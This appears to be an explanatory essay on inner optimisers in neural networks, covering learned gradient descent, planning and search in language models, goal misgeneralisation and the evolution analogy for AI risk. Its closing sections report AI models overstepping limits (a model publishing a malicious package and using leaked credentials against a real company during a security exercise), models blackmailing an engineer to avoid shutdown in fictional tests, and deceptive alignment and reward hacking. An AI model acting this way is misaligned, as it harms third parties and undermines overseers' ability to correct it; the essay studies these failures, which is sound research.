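Some evidence from language models fits the idea of a small temporary model. The copying step in the artificial networks is the same as the first half of an "induction head", a circuit that other researchers had found in language models. Language models get better at in-context learning around the time induction heads appear in training. Like the 2023 sequence-prediction networks, language models also sometimes get worse after the first few examples before they improve.

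But the second half of an induction head looks for earlier tokens that resemble the current one and predicts whatever followed them, which is different from gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this method does badly on their artificial sequences when each item contains many numbers, but it may do better on natural language. Zheng and colleagues list other proposals, including one in which a model infers which familiar topic it is dealing with. A large model could well use several of these methods.

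*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews a known equivalence that runs in the other direction. The output of any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals the output of its starting weights plus linear attention over every training input, with the error signals as the values. Linear attention and gradient descent are therefore closely related wherever they occur, so some similarity is to be expected and resemblance alone is less convincing. The evidence from the small networks is more convincing because they matched specific details, such as the step size and the errors on unfamiliar inputs. Comparable evidence for a large language model would need to identify the temporary model and show that changing it changes the output.

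### Learners that people build on purpose

In all of these networks, the learning algorithm was a by-product of training, but engineers can also build one in. The second paper by von Oswald and colleagues introduces a "mesa-layer", which at every point in a sequence calculates the linear model that best fits the keys and values so far, with a penalty on large weights. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the layer would find the correct weight of 2 for both pairs of examples above, because it solves for the weight directly and doesn't need a step size. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than standard transformers with seven layers.

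MesaNet is a later architecture based on the same idea. It and a related design use inner-loop rules to update their temporary models. Schlegel and colleagues adapted these rules for the outer loop, where they train the weights of ordinary networks.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind searched for the learning rule itself, using a large population of agents in many environments. They found a reinforcement learning rule that did better than hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. This kind of rule changes an agent's weights, whereas the networks of Duan and colleagues learn with frozen weights.

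With a mesa-layer or a discovered rule, the designers know where the learning happens. They also know a mesa-layer's inner objective, because they wrote it. When a network develops a learner by itself, researchers have to work out where the learning happens and what its objective is from the network's weights and activity. So far they have done this only for small networks on artificial tasks.

### Why a learner need not have aims in the world

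Von Oswald and colleagues call the learners in their transformers mesa-optimisers. The term is reasonable because the networks improve a temporary model according to a definite criterion, although one step of gradient descent is a very limited search. But it can also suggest an agent with plans, which nothing in the results supports.

The inner objective is the error that the temporary model makes on items already in the input. The calculation can reduce this error only by changing the temporary model. In the worked example, it can move the weight from 0 to 2, but it can't replace the 4 with a number that is easier to predict. The calculation doesn't represent actions or their consequences, so it can't rank one future above another. An agent with aims in the world would need options with different effects outside itself, a way to predict those effects and a standard for comparing them.

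Predictions affect the world when people act on them. If a network's outputs influenced its later training data, training could in principle favour predictions with convenient effects. That could not happen in these experiments, because a fixed process generated the sequences whatever the network predicted.

The inner objective can still be wrong for a task. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-prediction networks a regression problem as a sequence of alternating inputs and outputs, the networks treated every neighbouring pair as an example. If each output is twice its input, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4 contains the real examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also the false example (2, 2). Fitting all three gives a weight of about 1.56, so the prediction for an input of 3 is about 4.7 when it should be 6. The network has learned the wrong rule by a method that worked well in training.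 This leads only to a bad prediction, because the error is in a model of the data and not in a goal.

The networks that learned from reward are closer to being agents, because they choose actions that affect what they receive next and sometimes accept a loss now for a gain later. On tasks like those in training, they behave as if they were pursuing reward. However, the bandit experiments did not identify an objective inside the networks, so they don't show what such a network would pursue if reward were separated from the things that usually accompany it.

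## Planning and search in language models

A language model can search in two places. It can compare options within the computation that produces a single token, where the options exist only as internal activations. It can also search in its written reasoning, by making an attempt, checking it and trying something else over thousands of tokens.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit on serial steps that Vendrov pointed out. The computation for each token passes through the network's layers once. Attention lets a later token use activity from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. A chain of purely internal steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, no matter how many tokens the model processes. Writing a token avoids this limit because the token re-enters the network at the first layer. However, anything carried forward this way has to fit into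 the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the internal activity that produced it.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have argued that a system that takes constant time per token can't reason in a principled way on its own. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues accept that this limit also applies to unwritten planning, but point out that simple, heuristic planning could fit within it, as it does when people plan a few words ahead in speech.

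### Planning before a line is written

Predicting the next token already rewards a little look-ahead. A researcher who worked on Anthropic's study of its Claude models gave an example in the comments on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, the model has to anticipate "astronomer" to begin with "An" rather than "A".

Rhyme requires looking further ahead. In 2025 Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's activity into simpler features. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked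 for a rhyme only at the end.

The researchers then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the middle of the line. They also made the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a feature from another poem. This edit worked only when they made it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some or the model does not always plan.

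Keeping "rabbit" and "habit" active together looks something like comparing options, though the experiments did not identify a step that scores them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to write a context that leads up to it. The paper tests Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On prompts that needed "an" before a word such as "accountant", the largest model usually chose correctly, while the two smallest always chose "a". Amplifying the features for the planned word greatly improved results on failed "an" examples, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Those models seem to have part of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

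The same models planned much less in couplets. Features that signal that the second line is about to end made the models attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of each resulting line and let the steered models finish it again. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as when they finished the original lines, which had been written without steering. The earlier words in the steered lines had therefore done little to prepare for the rhyme.

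Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They added a steering vector, the average difference in activity between lines with two different rhymes, at one token near the end of the first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also took second lines written without steering, removed the last word and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and they conclude from this that planning starts at 1 billion weights. Part of this effect could come from the topic, since a first line ending in "night" makes "light" a likely subject anyway.

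The studies disagree partly because they intervene at different places in the text. Steering on the last word of the first line changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so it would also affect a model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test for a stored plan. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested it in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Yet when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of samples. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the largest Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from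 the last word to the line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a stored plan in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. In a separate test, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin treats these findings as limiting where Anthropic's result applies rather than refuting it, partly because the two studies used different methods to find features.

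Larger models therefore commonly seem to look a word or two ahead, but the evidence for a plan stored at the start of a line comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. Size helps but isn't enough, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights showed no such plan. Models also don't seem to look far ahead all the time. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

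Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which may reward planning more strongly.

### Learning to search from correct answers

Many developers now apply reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning and reward only a correct final answer. If a correct solution contains a failed attempt, a check that catches the error and a second attempt that works, the update makes all three more likely.

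Suppose a model gets a type of problem right on 30% of attempts. If it can recognise a correct answer and makes up to four independent attempts in one response, it succeeds 1 − 0.7⁴ of the time, or about 76%. Training therefore favours responses that check and retry, because they earn the reward more often than those that stop at the first answer, provided that the check is reliable and the response doesn't reach its length limit.

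The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning led the model to check its work and change strategy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without those examples, scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1, which had further training under human supervision, scored 79.8%, according to Nature Asia. It is easier to show that the models write this way than to show why. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review. Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models.

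Smaller experiments show the change in more detail. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about three billion weights each on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After about 30 steps of training, one of them, Qwen-2.5-3B, began to write much longer responses and get more answers right. For example, it would reject a product of 280 as too high. Later it mostly stopped commenting and wrote one combination after another until one worked. This is search by any of the earlier definitions, since the model generates candidates and compares them with an explicit target.

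### Whether reward creates the habits or strengthens them

The other model in the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, started at a similar low level and received the same training, but it reached only 30%, while Qwen reached about 60%. Even before training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples of such behaviour written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

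- With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning.
- Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, so Llama was not simply learning solutions.
- Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length, left it at about 30–35%. Extra tokens alone did not help.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Under reinforcement learning, models that already backtracked could find new ways to solve problems, while models that did not showed limited or mixed gains. Reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in successful responses.

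Another approach is to let the original ("base") model make many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell as training went on. The model had become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but it could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts.

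That result could depend on what the base model had already seen, which is hard to know for a model trained on the web. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training networks with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic stories. The original training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 also rose on problems with 15 to 20. The networks could therefore combine steps they had already learned into longer solutions than they had managed before.

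Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of a network's original training data came from a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the network's skills over to the new setting. When it was 1%, made up entirely of two-operation problems, the network improved substantially in the new setting, even on problems with 20 operations.

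Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which words account for this improvement. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the full gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

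The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. Choosing when to reconsider, and what to do next, seems to matter more than the word itself. The change was not trivial, even though the trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens. It read the whole text at every step to supply them, and they nearly doubled the average response, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

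This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits a base model already has and teaches it when to use them, and can then extend those habits to somewhat harder problems. Similarly, in Avida, earlier rewards for simpler functions made it possible for the complex function EQU to evolve.

### A proof that reward alone can teach tree search

A base model that already has some of the habits of search is useful, but not always necessary. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a very simple transformer can learn to search a tree even when all its trainable weights start at zero and it has no examples to copy.

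Every node of the tree has either k branches below it or none. One of the nodes with no branches below them ("leaves") is the goal. The agent starts at the top without a map, and at each node it learns only the node's identity and whether the node is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and it fails if it repeats an action at the same node. The only reward is for reaching the goal.

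The network has two attention heads, which read the record of the agent's moves. One finds the branches it has already tried at the current node and makes them less likely. The other favours going up at a wrong leaf and going down at an inner node. Suppose the top node A leads to B and C, B leads to leaves D and E, C leads to F and G, and the goal is F. One possible run is:

1. The agent goes down to B and then to D, which is a wrong leaf, so it goes back up.
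2. At B, the record rules out D. The agent tries E, which is also wrong, and goes back up.
3. At B, the record now rules out both branches. Going up becomes the most likely action, even though the other head favours going down.
4. At A, only C is left. The agent goes down to C and then to F.

This procedure is depth-first search, which finishes one branch before it starts another. Yang and colleagues first show that a set of weights can carry it out, and then that training finds such weights in two stages. After training on trees with one level of branches, the agent can avoid repeats and leave a wrong leaf, but it doesn't reliably leave an inner node whose branches have all failed (step 3), so it has to choose the right branch the first time. With three branches per node, its chance of success is roughly one in three on trees with two levels and one in nine on trees with three.

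Further training on trees with two levels fixes this. The theorem then guarantees a success rate as close to 100% as desired on trees up to any chosen depth L, wherever the goal is, even though no training tree had more than two levels. The number of training steps in the guarantee grows in proportion to kᴸ, so with three branches per node, raising L from 4 to 8 multiplies it by 81.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. Yang and colleagues fix most of the attention weights at zero, which leaves the network little to learn except the relevant comparisons. The codes for different nodes, actions and labels do not overlap. Training uses the exact average gradient, moves from easy trees to harder ones on a fixed schedule and freezes most of the weights in its second stage. Small experiments with noisy gradients, on trees with three branches per node and up to four levels, broadly agreed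 with the theory.

The proof is good evidence that gradient descent can find backtracking without a demonstration of it. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which have no such arrangement to guide them and usually face problems where wrong turns aren't labelled. The agent also searches by moving through the tree, not by simulating moves. In Wentworth's terms, this is search in the world, unless the tree consists of lines of reasoning that the model can write and abandon without acting on them.

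### Search that programmers add

Developers can also write a search procedure around a model. The simplest program requests many answers and picks one by a vote or a test. In more elaborate systems, such as Tree of Thoughts and Language Agent Tree Search, the program keeps a tree of partial solutions or actions, the model proposes and rates the next steps, and the program decides which branch to continue. Gandhi and colleagues point out that such methods typically produce each attempt without information from earlier ones, so they repeat work. A model that searches within its own text can read its earlier failures and avoid repeating them, but it is limited by how much text it can use well.

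A coding agent, for example, can combine both approaches. It may consider several causes of a bug in its written reasoning and choose one to fix. The surrounding program then applies the change, runs the tests and adds any errors to the text for the next attempt. The program may also run several copies of the agent and keep a version that passes. Developers can read and replace the tests, which form part of the objective, but not the standard the model used to choose a cause.

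External search also depends on a good scoring rule. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested power sampling, in which a program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns a higher probability. This rule can favour wrong answers, since a probable answer isn't necessarily correct. On a set of easier mathematics problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but versions of those models trained with reinforcement learning still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on competition problems, and it left more responses unfinished or stuck in repetition.

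### Whether models copied their search from people

Natural selection produced human brains, which are optimisers, and people have written down much of their reasoning. A network that learns to predict this text might therefore acquire search by copying the reasoning in it. If so, language models would be weaker evidence than the Sokoban networks for the claim that gradient descent produces optimisers by itself.

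The experiments on Countdown support this to some extent. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained backtracking, checking and similar habits, had a model rewrite them as worked answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Llama improved little when the same procedure used pages with almost none of these habits. Both sets were mathematical and had the same format, so the difference came from the habits the text demonstrated.

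But imitation can't fully explain these habits. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and checking were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections, but reinforcement learning can make them routine. It can also change the mix of habits. When Llama was first given examples of four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen later came to list combinations without comment, which suits a program that rewards only the answer, whether or not people write that way.

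Planning within a token is different, because a printed poem shows the finished line but not the poet's earlier choice of rhyme. If a model represents "rabbit" at the line break, it must have learned to do so because this helped with prediction, even though a person's planning produced the pattern in the text.

Most plausibly, language models first learn some search habits from human text, and reward then selects among those habits and extends them. Yang and colleagues' proof makes it unlikely that models need, in principle, to copy these habits, but it is still unclear whether a large model could develop them from text that contains no trial and error. Llama's poor results with the second set of web pages are only weak evidence that it couldn't, because the model had already learned from ordinary text and Gandhi and colleagues' reinforcement learning lasted just 250 steps.

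## Why the inner optimiser's goal can differ from the outer one's

A network that has learned to search uses some inner objective to choose among its options, and training shapes that objective only through the actions it produces. If two inner objectives lead to equally good actions in every training situation, they have the same loss, and training can settle on either. They may still lead to very different actions in new situations.

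Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn the full reward. If the doors are then blue and the mazes contain red objects that are not doors, the door-seeker still finds the doors, while the red-seeker goes just as skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the outer one in new conditions too, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data.

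If a few training mazes had blue doors, the two agents would score differently, though perhaps only slightly. If 1% of the mazes had a blue door and the red-seeker failed in all of them, it would average 0.99 instead of 1. Gradient descent would then favour seeking doors, but only because of its updates on that 1% of mazes.

Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as the task of matching the inner objective to the outer one. The outer alignment problem is to choose an outer objective that matches what the programmers want. They also describe **deceptive alignment**, in which an inner optimiser with a different objective performs well on the outer one during training in order to achieve its own.

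### Agents that competently pursued the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**, which happens when an agent's capabilities carry over to new conditions but its goal does not.

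They found the same pattern in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the yellow gem (89% of the time) |
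| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

Nothing in the training for the yellow line showed whether colour or shape mattered. In the last game, keys were scarce during training, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would have done well.

An average score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, not from seeking the coin.

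According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. An outer optimiser can therefore do better by its own criterion when it produces an agent that pursues a different goal.

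More variety in training often helps. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. These remedies all depend on someone knowing which feature to vary. *CoinRun* also tested an algorithm that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and its agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

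These results don't show that the agents had an inner objective in the strict sense. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets a low reward and its path is more probable under a policy that pursues some goal than under one that doesn't. This definition is based on behaviour, so a network could meet it with a rule such as "keep moving right", without comparing options. Even in CoinRun, the part of the network that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies, which doesn't fit well with the whole network having a single goal.

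### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much broader claim about goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, uses evolution to attack the intuition that selecting for friendly AI systems will produce friendly ones. The argument can be set out as follows:

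1. Natural selection kept genes according to how well they spread.
2. It produced people, who mostly pursue other things, such as tasty food and sex, and who sometimes decide not to have children.
3. In the conditions where these desires evolved, satisfying them tended to help people survive and reproduce. Technology such as contraception and processed food has weakened that connection.
4. Gradient descent is similar in the relevant respect, because it also keeps whatever scores well in a limited range of conditions and does not specify an inner objective.
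5. A trained system may therefore pursue goals that served the outer objective only in the conditions of its training.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that new technology can turn a small gap between the inner and outer goals into a large one, as it did with the taste for sugar and fat. Soares expects something similar with AI, and so thinks a system's helpfulness today probably won't last.

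The book's conclusion is stronger than the one in the list. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, paraphrases it this way: knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances, so nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful. The human example shows that goals can differ from the criterion that shaped them, but not that the difference is always unpredictable. The proxies in the game experiments were fairly easy to guess from the training levels.

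*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* accepts that gradient descent can give a system values that are useful at first but later prove misaligned. But it argues that a language model's values should be predictable from its training data, and much less relentless than those of a system that always maximises a single quantity. The essay breaks off before its planned defence of this claim. It also acknowledges two awkward cases: Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, and "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

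### Objections to the comparison with humans

The most common objection is that genes and weights do different jobs. Genes build reward circuits and learning rules, and a person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, rather than inheriting the desire. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce behaviour, which makes it more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. On this view, the learning worked, because the circuits rewarded sugar and fat and the person learned to seek them. The fault was in the reward, which makes this a failure of outer alignment. Pope has a related argument about how much faster learning is than selection.

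One reply is to change the analogy, comparing programmers to the genome and training to a person's lifetime. People still end up caring about things that would have been hard to predict from their reward circuits, such as superstitions and fashions, and some take drugs to change their own appetites. CoinRun is a better reply because it doesn't depend on an analogy. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, yet training produced an agent that ran past it. The objection weakens human evolution as evidence about neural networks, but it doesn't affect the mechanism.

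Unlike natural selection, developers can also test a product in unusual conditions and retrain it before releasing it. Nothing tested how early humans would respond to contraception. Developers may also become better at finding the causes of bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause directly.

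This difference is probably the best reason to expect AI developers to do better than evolution did. But it helps only with situations that developers think of testing, and it would help much less with a deceptively aligned system, which would behave well in tests. Some of the evidence below also suggests that retraining can remove a symptom without fixing the underlying problem.

Another objection is that a system trained on reward need not have reward as its goal. Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the weights, and the network need not represent it, let alone want it. If developers reward a system for helping people, it could learn to care about helping people. This is a good objection to some accounts of AI risk, which assume that the system will want reward and might therefore try to take control of whatever supplies it. It does not count against the argument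 from evolution, because in that argument too the product's goal can differ from the criterion. The important question is then which of the many goals that fit the training data the network is most likely to learn.

A language model's goals may depend heavily on the human text it is trained on. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters when it first trains on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the model's goals are more likely to resemble those of a recognisable character than to be entirely alien, which would make them easier to predict. However, human writing also contains many characters who would make bad assistants.

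There are more than eight billion people, so the pursuit of food, sex and company has not been a disaster for human genes so far. This is good evidence that an inner objective can differ from the outer one and still serve it fairly well, even after conditions have changed greatly.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that human technology is still limited. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy* gives the example of people moving their minds into artificial bodies without genomes, which would be a catastrophe by the standard of spreading genes. That example is speculative, but the reply doesn't depend on the particular technology. The human case also looks more reassuring than it should because natural selection still acts on people, so any inherited desire for more children will tend to spread. A trained network isn't corrected in this way after its release unless its developers keep training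 it.

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The CoinRun agent that had learned to run right got past the obstacles but missed the coin. An agent that had forgotten how to jump would have failed at the first obstacle. Langosco and colleagues argue that the first type of failure might be more dangerous, because an agent that is good at pursuing a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

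An optimiser's actions add up in a way that unrelated mistakes usually don't, although accidents can also be very serious. A navigation system that makes random errors will wander, and someone can often correct it, but one that is heading for the wrong destination will find a way around roadblocks. If it can model the people trying to redirect it, it may treat them as another obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a powerful search could lead to extreme actions far outside what the programmers intended.

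A wrong goal isn't enough for a catastrophe, however. At least five things would have to be true:

1. The system has goals that concern the world and remain fairly stable from one situation to another. The small transformers that learned gradient descent, for example, have no such goals.
2. These goals conflict with what people want, in a way that matters once the system has far more options.
3. The system has reason to gain power or resist correction. Langosco and colleagues cite arguments that many different goals would give it such a reason, since a system that has been shut down can't achieve much.
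4. It is capable enough to succeed despite human opposition, technical safeguards and other AI systems.
5. People fail to notice the problem in time, cannot fix it, or use the system anyway.

If each of these had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 59%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. People can therefore agree on how goals diverge and still disagree greatly about the risk. (These figures are only illustrations for one system. With many systems there would be more chances for something to go wrong, and serious harm would not require all five conditions.)

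The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion without qualification. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who agrees with about half of the book, finds that the book relies on two implicit premises as well as three explicit ones and proves rather less than it states. The argument about evolution mainly supports the condition that an AI's goals conflict with what people want, and gives much less support to the other conditions.

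### Evidence from current models

Current models sometimes behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. It is harder to tell whether the cause is a stable inner objective or learned habits that carry over badly to new situations.

The most serious documented cases include four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In security exercises, Claude models had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

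Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by rerunning the model from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of a task.

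This looks more like a bad generalisation of "complete the exercise" than a hidden goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal anything. A model with a fixed objective of getting the secret no matter what would presumably have continued even with unambiguous evidence. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But the tendency recurred in a simulated version of the exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

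The incidents also show the limits of testing. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because they never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on.

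Experiments on how alignment training generalises make the mechanism clearer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas, including ones where earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

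- About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.
- Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked as well as that larger set, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

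The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on near-copies of the dilemmas. The two kinds of training produced about the same score on one test but different behaviour elsewhere, as in the example of the red doors. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

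They trace the blackmail to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, they argue, the model relied on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave, including science fiction, and was not acting on a stable desire to survive. Two findings support this. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and a fixed inner objective should not depend so much on a name. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These results fit better with a model that can act as several characters and has not learned to be the intended one in every situation.

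Owain Evans, who studies emergent misalignment, holds a similar view. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview, Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in language models works through such characters and not through an alien agent underneath. But Evans also thinks that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, may reflect a drive for reward that is not fully part of the assistant character. In Evans's experiments, common remedies made misaligned models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when prompts resembled the original bad training. This behaviour still depends on context, but it means a good test result can be misleading even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

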